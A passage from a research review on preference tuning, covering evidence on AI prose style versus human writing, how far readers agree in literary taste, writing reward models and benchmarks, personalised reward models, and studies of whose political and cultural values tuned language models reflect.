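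The distinction between style and ability calls for caution. The prompted models had also received 20 excerpts and a request to imitate them, but they could not drop their usual style. Fine-tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompts, and the training data included the rest of the book from which each scene came. It may therefore have taught the model techniques as well as removing habits. To separate these effects, researchers could fine-tune a model on plain, competent prose by many writers. If experts still came to prefer its work, the reason would more likely be the removal of the default style than the learning of one author's technique.

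The experts' preference for the fine-tuned model's writing was also slight, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. The comparison used only 30 AI excerpts, each paired with three human ones. The human writers were talented but early in their careers, and they were imitating another author's voice from a detailed summary. The result does not show that a model can write better than Atwood or Rushdie, or better than the same writers working in their own voices.

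Fine-tuning also made the AI excerpts more popular with general readers, which is harder to explain if models take on their raters' tastes. In a Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between the AI and human excerpts is half the logarithm of the odds ratio. When general readers judged quality, this difference rose from 0.30 for the prompted models to 0.85 for the fine-tuned model, so we would expect them to prefer the fine-tuned model's writing to the prompted models' about 63% of the time. For experts, we would expect 79%. These estimates are rough because the two conditions used different sets of authors and nobody compared the two kinds of AI excerpt directly.

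If the estimates are roughly right, lay readers don't like the default style best, though it suits them better than it suits experts. This fits the by-product view, but it is also compatible with a modest version of the raters' view. Raters can only choose between the answers they are shown, so paying experts to compare two clichéd stories would not let them choose better prose than those stories contain.

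GPT-4o could take on 30 different voices after training that cost a median of $81 per author, including the cost of generating a novel's worth of text, so it probably had much of the necessary range from pretraining. Later training may then have narrowed what it writes by default. Marco and colleagues cite a supporting study by Lu and others (2024), which found that tuning on human preferences reduced models' originality by about 30%, measured by how far a text could be pieced together from snippets on the web. However, Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test a base model, so their experiment can't show at which stage the default style arose.

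### Blind comparisons in 2026

In March 2026, The New York Times published a quiz that paired short passages by five well-known authors with versions by Claude Opus 4.5. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the results for each pair:

| Author of the human passage | Readers who preferred Claude's version |
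|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin | 49% |
| Carl Sagan | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop | 48% |

These figures average 51%, not 54%. The two sources may differ because they recorded the results at different times, or because one counted readers and the other counted choices. Either way, Claude's lead depended on the popular science passage, since it averaged 48% on the four literary passages.

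The quiz tests quick choices well, but it is a poor test of literary skill because each passage had only about 50 to 75 words and no surrounding story. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post by a reader who took the quiz, points out that the AI had also selected the human passages, that not all of them were especially good, and that lovers of American poetry would recognise one immediately.

The LessWrong post's author preferred the human version every time and explained why. McCarthy's comparison of war to stone works in several ways, since both endure and both existed before people. In its reply to Le Guin, Claude warns that curing a fever will make it "rise again somewhere", but never explains how. Another reader disagreed in the comments about Claude's reply to Mantel, which describes a man whose letters carry several meanings, and defended it as a passage with hidden meanings of its own.

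Three of Claude's five passages also use the "not X, but Y" construction. The narrator in the reply to Mantel says, "Ambiguity was not weakness. It was survival." The reply to Sagan, the most popular AI passage in the quiz, uses the device too. It evidently did not put many readers off in a single short passage, though that doesn't show they liked it. Training a model on such choices would do little to discourage the device.

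Readers have also preferred AI writing when judging complete short stories. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University recruited 1,682 adults, each of whom read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports that readers often rated the AI stories more highly, though they placed greater value on human authorship. The sample of readers was large, but with only three stories on each side, the result could depend heavily on which human stories the researchers chose.

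The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a similar test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words, half by AI and half by established authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the 964 voters preferred the AI stories. Readers of a fantasy author's blog probably know the genre better than the average person, so inexperience is a less convincing explanation here than for Porter and Machery's poems.

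Readers do not necessarily like newer models' writing much more than older models'. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a test in which readers compared stories by models that reason before answering with stories by models that don't. Readers preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's 60–63% of the time, but DeepSeek's reasoning model won only 43% of comparisons with its counterpart, a result consistent with chance. An LLM judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs. Developers who relied on that judge could treat a mild and inconsistent human preference as nearly universal.

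### Reading for longer

Most of these tests used texts that take at most a few minutes to read. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) describes a longer test, in which 15 avid readers read 8,000-word book excerpts in both human and AI translations. They preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases when judging whole excerpts, and in 522 of 772 when judging smaller sections. Only the second result was statistically significant, but the shares were similar (63% and 68%), so closer reading changed their preference little. The readers often found the AI translations readable and had trouble telling which was which. Because the plots and characters came from human authors, the test doesn't show how these readers would judge a long story that a model had invented.

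Plot is also missing from the evidence about fine-tuning, because Chakrabarty and colleagues gave both writers and models a summary of each scene. *StoryScope* (2026) suggests that this omission matters. It analyzed the narrative features of stories written from 10,272 prompts, each answered by one human author and five models. Classifiers could distinguish the models' stories from the human ones by their narrative choices, even without clues from surface style. A model fine-tuned to write sentences like Atwood's might still construct plots the way chatbots do, and a 450-word excerpt would not reveal it. To find out whether experts would still prefer its work, researchers would have to let the model choose the plot too, and ask the experts to read whole stories.

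## Whether there is a common taste for a model to match

Expert and lay readers often prefer different texts, and readers within each group also disagree, which makes it hard to say how well a model matches human taste. Predicting 65% of readers' choices is a poor result if readers nearly always agree, but a very good one if they agree only slightly more often than chance. Any such score should be compared with the highest accuracy a predictor could reach, given how often people agree with one another and with their own earlier judgements.

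### Working out the ceiling

Suppose a share p of readers prefer the more popular of two stories. A model that must give the same verdict for everyone does best by choosing that story, and it then agrees with a randomly chosen reader with probability p. The highest agreement rate it can reach on a dataset is the average of p over all pairs. If p is 0.7 for every pair, the model can match individual readers at most 70% of the time.

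Many datasets record the majority vote of three readers instead. The chance that this vote goes to the more popular story is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.7, that is 78.4%. The same model would score about eight points higher against the panel than against individuals, only because a panel is less erratic than one person.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, worked out a ceiling for how well a model can match designers' taste in graphic design. Panels of five professional designers compared images from four generators. A single designer matched the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, and none of nine existing judges and scoring models reached 55%. Guessing would give 50%, so the trained model covered nearly half the distance from chance to a single designer's score.

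The ceiling also depends on which pairs people see. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three professional annotators compared responses from a small model before and after it was trained for creative writing. They were unanimous on 70.8% of the pairs, so the average annotator sided with the majority about 90% of the time. People agree less when both options are good. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), 15 listeners compared clips from commercial speech generators. When the researchers split the listeners into random halves, the two halves' majorities agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 81% for a dataset of speech with more audible flaws. If writing follows the same pattern, readers will agree less as models improve, and the ceiling will fall.

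### When a majority hides two groups

Suppose 100 readers compare a spare opening to a story with an ornate one. Sixty always prefer spare prose and forty always prefer ornate prose. The spare opening wins the majority vote, so a judge that always picks spare prose agrees with that vote every time. The judge also agrees with 60% of the readers' individual choices, but that figure is an average over sixty readers it always agrees with and forty it never agrees with.

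*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a similar example, in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats.

But the same votes could come from a population in which every reader is undecided and picks the spare opening 60% of the time. A personal model would raise accuracy from 60% to 100% in the divided population but would not help in the undecided one. Researchers have to ask the same readers again to tell the two populations apart. Divided readers would all repeat their choice, whereas an undecided reader would give the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

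### How far people agree with themselves

*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tested how well a system could predict individual people's taste in photographs. Thirty people in their twenties rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5, and a language model interviewed each of them about their preferences. The researchers trained a prediction system on the interviews and most of the ratings, then tested it on 45 photographs it had not seen. Its predictions were off by 0.549 points on average. When the participants rated those 45 photographs again more than two weeks later, their second ratings differed from their first by more than the system's error. Participants who tried to predict another person's ratings, after studying that person's other ratings and interview, did worst, and their mistakes tended towards their own tastes.

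Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self can. But the comparison favours the AI. Suppose each rating is a settled opinion plus independent random variation with variance σ². The difference between two ratings of the same photograph then has a variance of 2σ². A model that knew the settled opinion perfectly would miss the first rating with a variance of only σ², so its typical error would be about 71% of the typical difference between the two ratings. A model can therefore predict the first rating better than the second rating does, even if it falls well short of capturing the person's taste perfectly.

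The interviews also added very little. Without them, the system's average error was 0.552.

### Sixty readers and their choices

The most direct evidence about literary taste comes from Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*. They recruited 60 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, and asked each to judge 100 pairs of excerpts of about 150 words. The excerpts came from old and modern fiction, poetry, Reddit stories and workshop stories by skilled writers. Three people judged each of the 2,000 pairs, 600 of which set a human text against one by Claude or GPT-4.1. Before judging, participants answered questions about how often they read, which genres they enjoyed and what they valued in a text.

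Agreement was minimal. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, averaged 0.14. If the two excerpts in a pair were equally likely to win and few people answered "unsure", two readers agreed about 57% of the time. The share p then follows from

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.57

which gives a p of about 0.69. A model that knew only the readers' common taste could therefore match an individual at most about 69% of the time, and a majority of three at most about 77%. Both ceilings are lower if some pairs divided readers more evenly than others.

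Chung and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each reader on 90 of that person's choices and tested it on the other 10. These personal models were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 67.7% for a collective model trained to predict the majority vote. The personal score is above the ceiling for common taste, so it looks like good evidence that readers have stable tastes of their own.

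This evidence is weaker because they tested each model after each of ten rounds of training and reported the best result. If ten models guessed independently, the best would score about 74% on average on a ten-pair test. Successive versions of one model are not independent, so the true inflation is smaller, but it could still account for much of the lead. The collective model's tests had up to 200 pairs, so chance could inflate its results far less. Personal models based on logistic regression, which did not involve picking the best round, reached only about 62%.

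Readers' stated tastes predicted their choices poorly. The most successful method used survey answers to adjust a common model of taste, and it predicted new readers' choices 63.4% of the time. That is below the 69% ceiling, so much of the accuracy may have come from the common model. OpenAI's o4-mini was 61.4% accurate when given a reader's survey answers, and 59.2% accurate when also given five of that reader's choices. The survey answers were still somewhat informative. For example, all nine members of one group with similar choices said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers, and the group tended to choose suspenseful excerpts.

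Although the readers otherwise agreed on little, they generally favoured suspense and vivid sensory detail, and disliked repetition and fragmented sentences. Only six of the 60 preferred the human texts to the AI ones more often than not, which fits the earlier evidence that lay readers like models' default style.

### Stories with more votes

Two other datasets test how well models predict readers' choices, but they define the better text differently.

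| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the texts | Reddit users | 20 language models |
| Which text counts as better | The one with more upvotes | The one that trained annotators scored higher |
| Best off-the-shelf judge | 73% | 68.7% English, 62.7% Chinese |
| Best reward model | 78% | 81.8% English, 73.3% Chinese |

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) paired stories written for the same prompt on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt, and counted the one with more upvotes as better. To make the votes more meaningful, they required at least 10 upvotes per story and a gap of at least 25%. The winning story also had to be the later one, so that it could not win by having been online longer. Longer stories won about 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted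 the winner.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best off-the-shelf judge, with 73% accuracy. A reward model based on Llama 8B and trained on 43,827 pairs reached 78%. A model trained to name the winner directly did equally well, but its accuracy fell to 72% when it was also trained to write out its reasoning first.

Upvotes do not measure how many readers would choose each story if they saw both, so we cannot tell how close 78% is to the ceiling. Many voters may have read only one of the two stories. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, timing and an author's reputation can also affect the votes.

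The reward model predicted other readers' preferences poorly. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the story the reward model ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest. The crowdworkers chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin between the top and bottom of 64 stories, though the researchers regard it as confirmation that the model generalises. Perhaps the stories were too alike for anyone to have a strong preference. On five other sets of writing comparisons, the reward model scored 66.8% on imitations of famous authors and between 47% and 54% on the rest, which were mostly edited or machine-written texts.

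A model that does well on LitBench has therefore learned what one forum's voters reward, some of which may not be literary quality in general. Developers have already begun to train on these votes. For example, *EnGRICH* (2026) describes reward models trained partly on LitBench pairs.

### Texts that trained annotators scored higher

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in genres from poetry to product manuals. Four annotators for English and seven for Chinese had eight hours of training, then scored texts from 0 to 3 for creativity and craft. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. They also removed texts with serious errors of fact or grammar, so that a judge could not succeed just by spotting mistakes.

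Most models did little better than guessing. Four conventional reward models averaged 52.7%, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%. The exception was RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper's discussion gives the best bilingual reward model's score as only 62.5%, but that is another model's score and conflicts with the paper's results.

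The average for the four conventional reward models also warrants some caution. Nvidia designed one of them for mathematics, and two have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

*Beyond Correctness* attributes the best model's success to its reasoning. Other evidence makes this doubtful. A second reasoning reward model of the same size scored only 56.8% in English, judges that reasoned had no consistent advantage over those that didn't, and reasoning lowered accuracy on LitBench.

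Scores also varied greatly by genre. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the annotators on 72% of English poems but only 17.4% of English scripts. The percentages imply only about 25 pairs of poems and 23 pairs of scripts, so both scores are imprecise. Still, 13 of the 14 judges did worse than guessing on the scripts. DeepSeek-R1 picked the losing script 83% of the time, so it can evidently tell the two apart, and its taste in scripts is close to the opposite of the annotators'.

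Newer models have not clearly improved. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on 263 of the pairs. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4%, GLM-5.1 59.1% and Qwen3-32B 63.9% with reasoning turned on. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about six points. Adding written criteria raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% but did not help the other three.

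Disagreement among the annotators can't explain these results. At least two of three annotators agreed on every pair, so on average an annotator matched the recorded verdict at least 67% of the time. But the annotators had practised on 50 shared examples and discussed their disagreements, which probably brought their tastes closer together. The dataset represents a small group that learned a common standard. Untrained readers might have agreed with one another, and with the models, more or less often.

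### Tuning to the average

If people disagree this much, developers have to decide whose taste a model should match. Preference tuning usually pools everyone's choices, and there is a good case for this. A pooled model works for a new user from the first message, and it gives everyone the same standard, which outsiders can inspect and criticise. Common taste is also fairly easy to predict. In Chung and colleagues' experiment, o4-mini, given no examples, predicted majority votes about as well as the model trained on such votes.

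Tuning a model to readers' average taste makes its writing bland. Suppose half of all readers love spare prose and half love ornate prose. Each reader gives the preferred style 2 and the other −2, and everyone gives a middling style 0.5. The spare and ornate styles both average 0, so the middling style has the highest average, although it is nobody's favourite. Gârbacea calls this "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in only one size. The advantage of the middling style is that nobody dislikes it. That may be what people want from an assistant that writes emails, but it is a poor aim for fiction.

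### Personal reward models

Training a separate model for every reader, as Chung and colleagues did, would be expensive for a service with many users. A personalised reward model can instead share most of what it learns:

r(u, x, y) = s(x, y) + w(u) · f(x, y)

Here, s is the part of the reward that all users share, f is a list of features of answer y to prompt x, and w(u) is a list of weights for user u. Someone who likes dialogue and dislikes ornament would have a positive weight for dialogue and a negative weight for ornament. The system can estimate each user's weights from that user's choices while it learns s from everyone's. Other designs give each user a small set of extra parameters or describe the user's preferences in the prompt.

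The best argument for personal tuning is that it can serve readers with minority tastes without making the model worse for anyone else. Gârbacea argues that people who seem content with a model tuned on pooled preferences may not realise how much better a personal one would suit them. Personal tuning helps most when readers have firm but differing tastes and least when they have no firm preferences, and the evidence from LiteraryTaste does not clearly distinguish these cases.

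Personal tuning could also trap readers in an echo chamber. People often acquire a taste by reading something they did not expect to like. A model that writes only what someone already enjoys removes that opportunity, and the resulting choices are then taken as further evidence of what the person wants. Gârbacea also warns that a detailed profile would help a company manipulate its users or gradually shift their preferences in a profitable direction.

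Gârbacea proposes limiting what developers may personalise. Tone, length and format could vary with the user, but accuracy and safety would stay the same for everyone, and the system would deliberately show people unfamiliar views. The limits on accuracy and safety would do little to prevent a literary echo chamber, because developers could still personalise style. Showing people unfamiliar views is more promising, but developers would have to accept that users will sometimes like an answer less.

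### Letting skilled readers set the standard

A third possibility is to follow people who have read widely and can explain their judgements. Other readers can check their reasons, which they can't do with a bare vote. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that readers with creative writing training often objected to the same phrases. For example, two of three found a metaphor about uncooked spaghetti awkward. Following expert readers could also lead a model towards writing that most users would not have asked for but might come to enjoy.

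Models can predict part of what experts like. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to mark which expressions in short passages were original and which did not fit their context. They then had GPT-5 find such expressions in other texts. In comparisons between writers' and models' imitations of famous authors, a one-unit increase in one text's lead in novelty multiplied by 1.88 the odds that an expert preferred it. In votes from LMArena, the figure was 1.24, just short of statistical significance. LMArena's voters were less likely to prefer a text with expressions that did not fit the context, but such expressions had no detectable effect on the experts' choices.

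The two groups judged different texts, so expertise may not explain the contrast. GPT-5 was also much worse at finding ill-fitting expressions than original ones, which could have hidden the experts' dislike of the ill-fitting ones.

The writers also did not agree strongly about individual expressions. They called only 7% of expressions novel, and people who each marked 7% at random would score about 0.74 for agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The writers scored 0.78. Experts may agree more about whole passages than about single phrases, though Zhu and colleagues' designers had trouble agreeing about whole images.

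The main problem with an expert standard is that someone has to choose the experts. WritingPreferenceBench's English verdicts come from four people, and a different four might have preferred different scripts. Lay readers also have reason to object if a model they use every day follows the taste of a small profession. Philosophers and sociologists have long disagreed about whether such a standard can be more than one group's taste. Kant thought that when people call something beautiful, they claim that everyone should agree, while Bourdieu traced taste to social position.

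Developers could use a common or expert standard to rule out weak writing and let personal taste decide the rest, because readers agree far more when one text is clearly weaker than when both are competent. An ordinary reward model can't separate these two kinds of judgment, because it gives each text a single score. If half of all readers love one story and half love the other, it learns to score the two equally, just as it would if no reader had a preference.

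## Whose moral and political values tuned models reflect

Pollsters have measured people's disagreements about politics and religion far more thoroughly than their disagreements about fiction. Researchers can therefore ask a language model the questions from a poll and see whose answers are most like the model's.

### Comparing a model with a population

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans. For each question, they recorded the probability that a model assigned to each answer, left out the option of refusing, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. They then compared this distribution with the answers of the American public as a whole and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

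Most poll questions have ordered answers, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" should count as closer than one that answers "not at all". The researchers therefore chose the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. With N ordered answers, the distance is

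W = |M(1) − G(1)| + |M(2) − G(2)| + … + |M(N − 1) − G(N − 1)|

Here M(k) is the model's total probability for the first k answers, and G(k) is the share of the group that chose one of them. The score for each question is 1 − W/(N − 1), and the average over all questions measures how well the model matches the group. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose 50% of a group worry about crime a great deal, 30% a fair amount, 15% not much and 5% not at all. The group's running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. A model that always answers "a great deal" has totals of 1, 1 and 1, so W is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.75, and the score is 1 − 0.75/3 = 0.75. A model that picks one of the four answers at random has totals of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which also give a W of 0.75, so it gets the same score as the model that always gives the group's most common answer.

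### Models before and after human feedback

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All of them matched the American public less well than even the least typical of the 60 groups did. For most models, the gap was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. These are the scores of an OpenAI base model and of a later one tuned with human feedback:

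| Americans who call themselves | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model's answers were further than the base model's from those of every group, including liberals, but the difference was smallest for liberals, so the tuned model leans left only in relative terms. Much of the added distance probably came from lost variety, because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than any group of Democrats would give him. We would expect this if tuning amplifies a majority opinion in the same way that it amplifies a mild preference for lists.

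OpenAI's tuned models best matched people who were liberal, well educated, well off and not religious. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT were broadly similar, and almost none were 65 or over. But the base models also matched older people poorly, so the raters can't be the only reason for that gap. AI21's tuned model stayed close to its base models, and even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved the match a little, but the model still matched some groups better than others.

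Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, looked beyond the United States and tested separate stages of training, using nine models of about 7 billion parameters from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. In one test, the models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. The base models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral raised accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. The gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning changed the results much less.

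Tuning mostly improved the models' performance in other languages, even though the developers were aiming to build English assistants. On a reading test in nine languages, most scores improved and none fell significantly. Ryan and colleagues found that 13.1% of the fine-tuning data for one of the models, Tülu 2, was in languages other than English, apparently by accident. Only 71 examples were in Bengali, and every tuned model became worse at answering questions in that language.

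The test of opinions used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. After tuning, the models' answers moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. Every model went from being closer to Nigerian opinion before tuning to being closer to American opinion afterwards. American raters can't be the direct cause in most cases, because three of the four preference-tuned models had learned from GPT-4's judgements instead of people's.

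### More recent models

Later studies agree that tuned models lean left but disagree about how far. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that the base models in three open families had almost no overall political bias and the instruction-tuned versions were all further left, though none was extreme. GPT-4.1 looks much more partisan in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), where it scored below −8 for both economic and social questions on the Political Compass Test, an online quiz scored from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10. Fine-tuning on a left-coded dataset about music moved it slightly further left, another sign that data about taste can affect values.

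*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that asking a model to adopt a persona brought its answers closer to those of every group tested except liberals. The simplest explanation is that its ordinary answers were already close to liberal opinion. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages on 14 topics and found that the position a model treats as neutral shifts with the language of the question, though no language produces the same lean on every topic.

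### What reward models favour

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether tuned models' left lean already exists in reward models. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, in a similar style. Three published reward models, trained on ordinary preference data, all gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements.

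The researchers then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, starting from base models that had never learned from human preferences. The four training sets covered everyday facts, science, entities in Wikipedia and common misconceptions, and the researchers removed the small amount of political content they found. They trained models of three sizes on each set. Of the 12 resulting models, 11 favoured the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually leaned further left.

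No rater had expressed a political preference in this training, so the lean must have come from somewhere else. Fulay and colleagues checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared superficial wording, but a simple model of three-word sequences showed a similar lean only for the everyday facts. The base models may have learned from pretraining that scientific sources and left-leaning positions often go together, especially on climate and energy. That would not explain why the reward models also favoured the left on labour unions, though they favoured the right on taxation. GPT-3.5 may also have written more natural or persuasive statements for one side, which would affect every comparison.

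Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, got a result that seems to conflict with this. Elle had seven reward models score each possible answer to the Pew questions, and turned the scores into probabilities:

P(answer) = exp(reward of answer) / sum of exp(reward) over all answers

The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, as measured by Wasserstein distance. They matched people with strong political views less well. Two of the seven, UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, were apparently among the models that Fulay and colleagues had found to lean left.

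The formula may explain some of the conflict. If a reward model's scores for the answers are close together, the probabilities are nearly equal, and the model will best match the group with the most divided opinions, whichever answer scores highest. Elle found that the overall level of the match depended mainly on the reward model, while the order of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. A shared lean would produce that pattern, but so would fairly even probabilities in all seven models. Comparing each reward model's top-ranked answer with each group's most popular answer would avoid the problem.

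A reward model's preferences also don't always carry over to the language model it trains. Ryan and colleagues had the Starling reward model score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' opinions of other countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the language model tuned with it ranked countries much as its base model did. Questions like these were probably rare during tuning, so the reward model had little chance to influence the answers.

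The same caution applies to the low scores that Christian and colleagues found for words naming minority groups when they searched reward models' vocabularies. They compared the rankings of ten reward models with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. "Black people" ranked about 200th of more than 7,000 items among the users and 6,591st in the models' average ranking. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th among the users and 5,913th in the models' average ranking.

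Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may be responsible. If the name of a group appears mostly in hateful answers, which raters rightly reject, a reward model can learn to give low scores to the name itself. Software that detects hate speech has made the same mistake with words such as "Muslim". The low rank for sex fits this explanation, since harmlessness training also discourages sexual content. But the website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures. The name of an ethnic group would also rarely be a sensible answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?", so a low score could partly reflect how odd the reply is.

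A low score for a name also doesn't mean that a tuned chatbot will treat members of the group badly. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites a study in which instruction-tuned models favoured Black and female job applicants but put applicants with disabilities at a disadvantage. These effects were much weaker in base models.

### Who supplied the judgements

Most developers say little about their raters, but three public datasets give some idea of how much the people behind preference data can vary:

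| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons or rated exchanges | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a site for paid research, to recruit participants born in 75 countries. The American and British samples roughly matched the census for age, sex and ethnicity, and the researchers balanced the rest across world regions as well as they could. Everyone spoke English, and the full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies from 1 to 100. Unlike most raters, they had no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

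Participants' favourite models depended on who they were. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose seven places among participants from Africa, and a Llama model of the same size fell seven places among those from Asia. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different samples of people choose one model for everybody. When only American men chose, other Americans tended to get a model they liked less. Compared with a representative sample of 100 people, a sample of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for Americans who were not white.

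When Americans saw four models' replies side by side, they rated even the most popular model's reply highest no more than 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a model chosen at random.

### Answers that never reach the raters

Raters can't show a preference for a view that no answer expresses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, part of the Community Alignment project at Meta. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose among four replies. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was Llama 3.3's ordinary answer.

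The survey used two dimensions from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. In all five countries, people's choices were spread widely around the middle of both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English. Nearly all the models had average scores in the region of secular values and self-expression, which contained only 41% of people's scores.

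The 41% figure may exaggerate the mismatch. Someone who chose at random would score near the middle and count as unrepresented, even if the models' answers suited them. The main analysis also left out every case where someone chose Llama's ordinary answer, though these cases are direct evidence that some people liked what a model normally writes. The survey still shows that the models' answers are much more alike than people's preferences.

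This similarity affects preference tuning because developers usually get answers to compare by sampling the same model several times. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement, and the model offers religious comfort 4% of the time and secular comfort otherwise. The chance that four independent answers include at least one religious one is

1 − (1 − 0.04)⁴ ≈ 15%

Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across models, sets of four answers contained a traditional one only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, a religious rater has to choose among four secular answers. The sets contained an answer that emphasised security 30% of the time. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help.

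Community Alignment's method, in which one model writes a set of answers with diverse values, raised these shares to 60% and 53%. The models evidently could write traditional answers but rarely did so by default. To test the effect on training, the researchers had a GPT-4o judge choose the answer that best fitted a given value, then tuned Llama models on the choices. Models tuned on ordinary samples, even samples from 21 different models, beat the originals on that value only slightly more often than chance. Those tuned on the deliberately varied answers won around 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that recruiting more representative raters is not enough if the answers they compare are all alike. It does not measure how well the models would suit real people, because the same judge made the choices and scored the results.

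### Survey answers and behaviour

Few people use a chatbot to fill in questionnaires, so the lean that Santurkar and colleagues measured with opinion surveys might not appear in open conversation, as they acknowledge. Their models almost never refused to answer the survey questions, for instance, though developers train chatbots to avoid taking sides on contentious issues.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested 66 models on 75 questions from Smartvote, a Swiss site that matches voters with candidates, and on actual Swiss referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing politicians on the Smartvote questions, but they agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right on the referendums. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. These models would therefore look left-wing on a questionnaire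 but mostly advise voters against change.

Asking models about themselves works no better. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's behaviour correlated less with its own self-description (0.24) than with other models' self-descriptions (0.35). People are not entirely consistent either. What PRISM's participants said they wanted from a language model was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing one.

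### Whether a model should match the public

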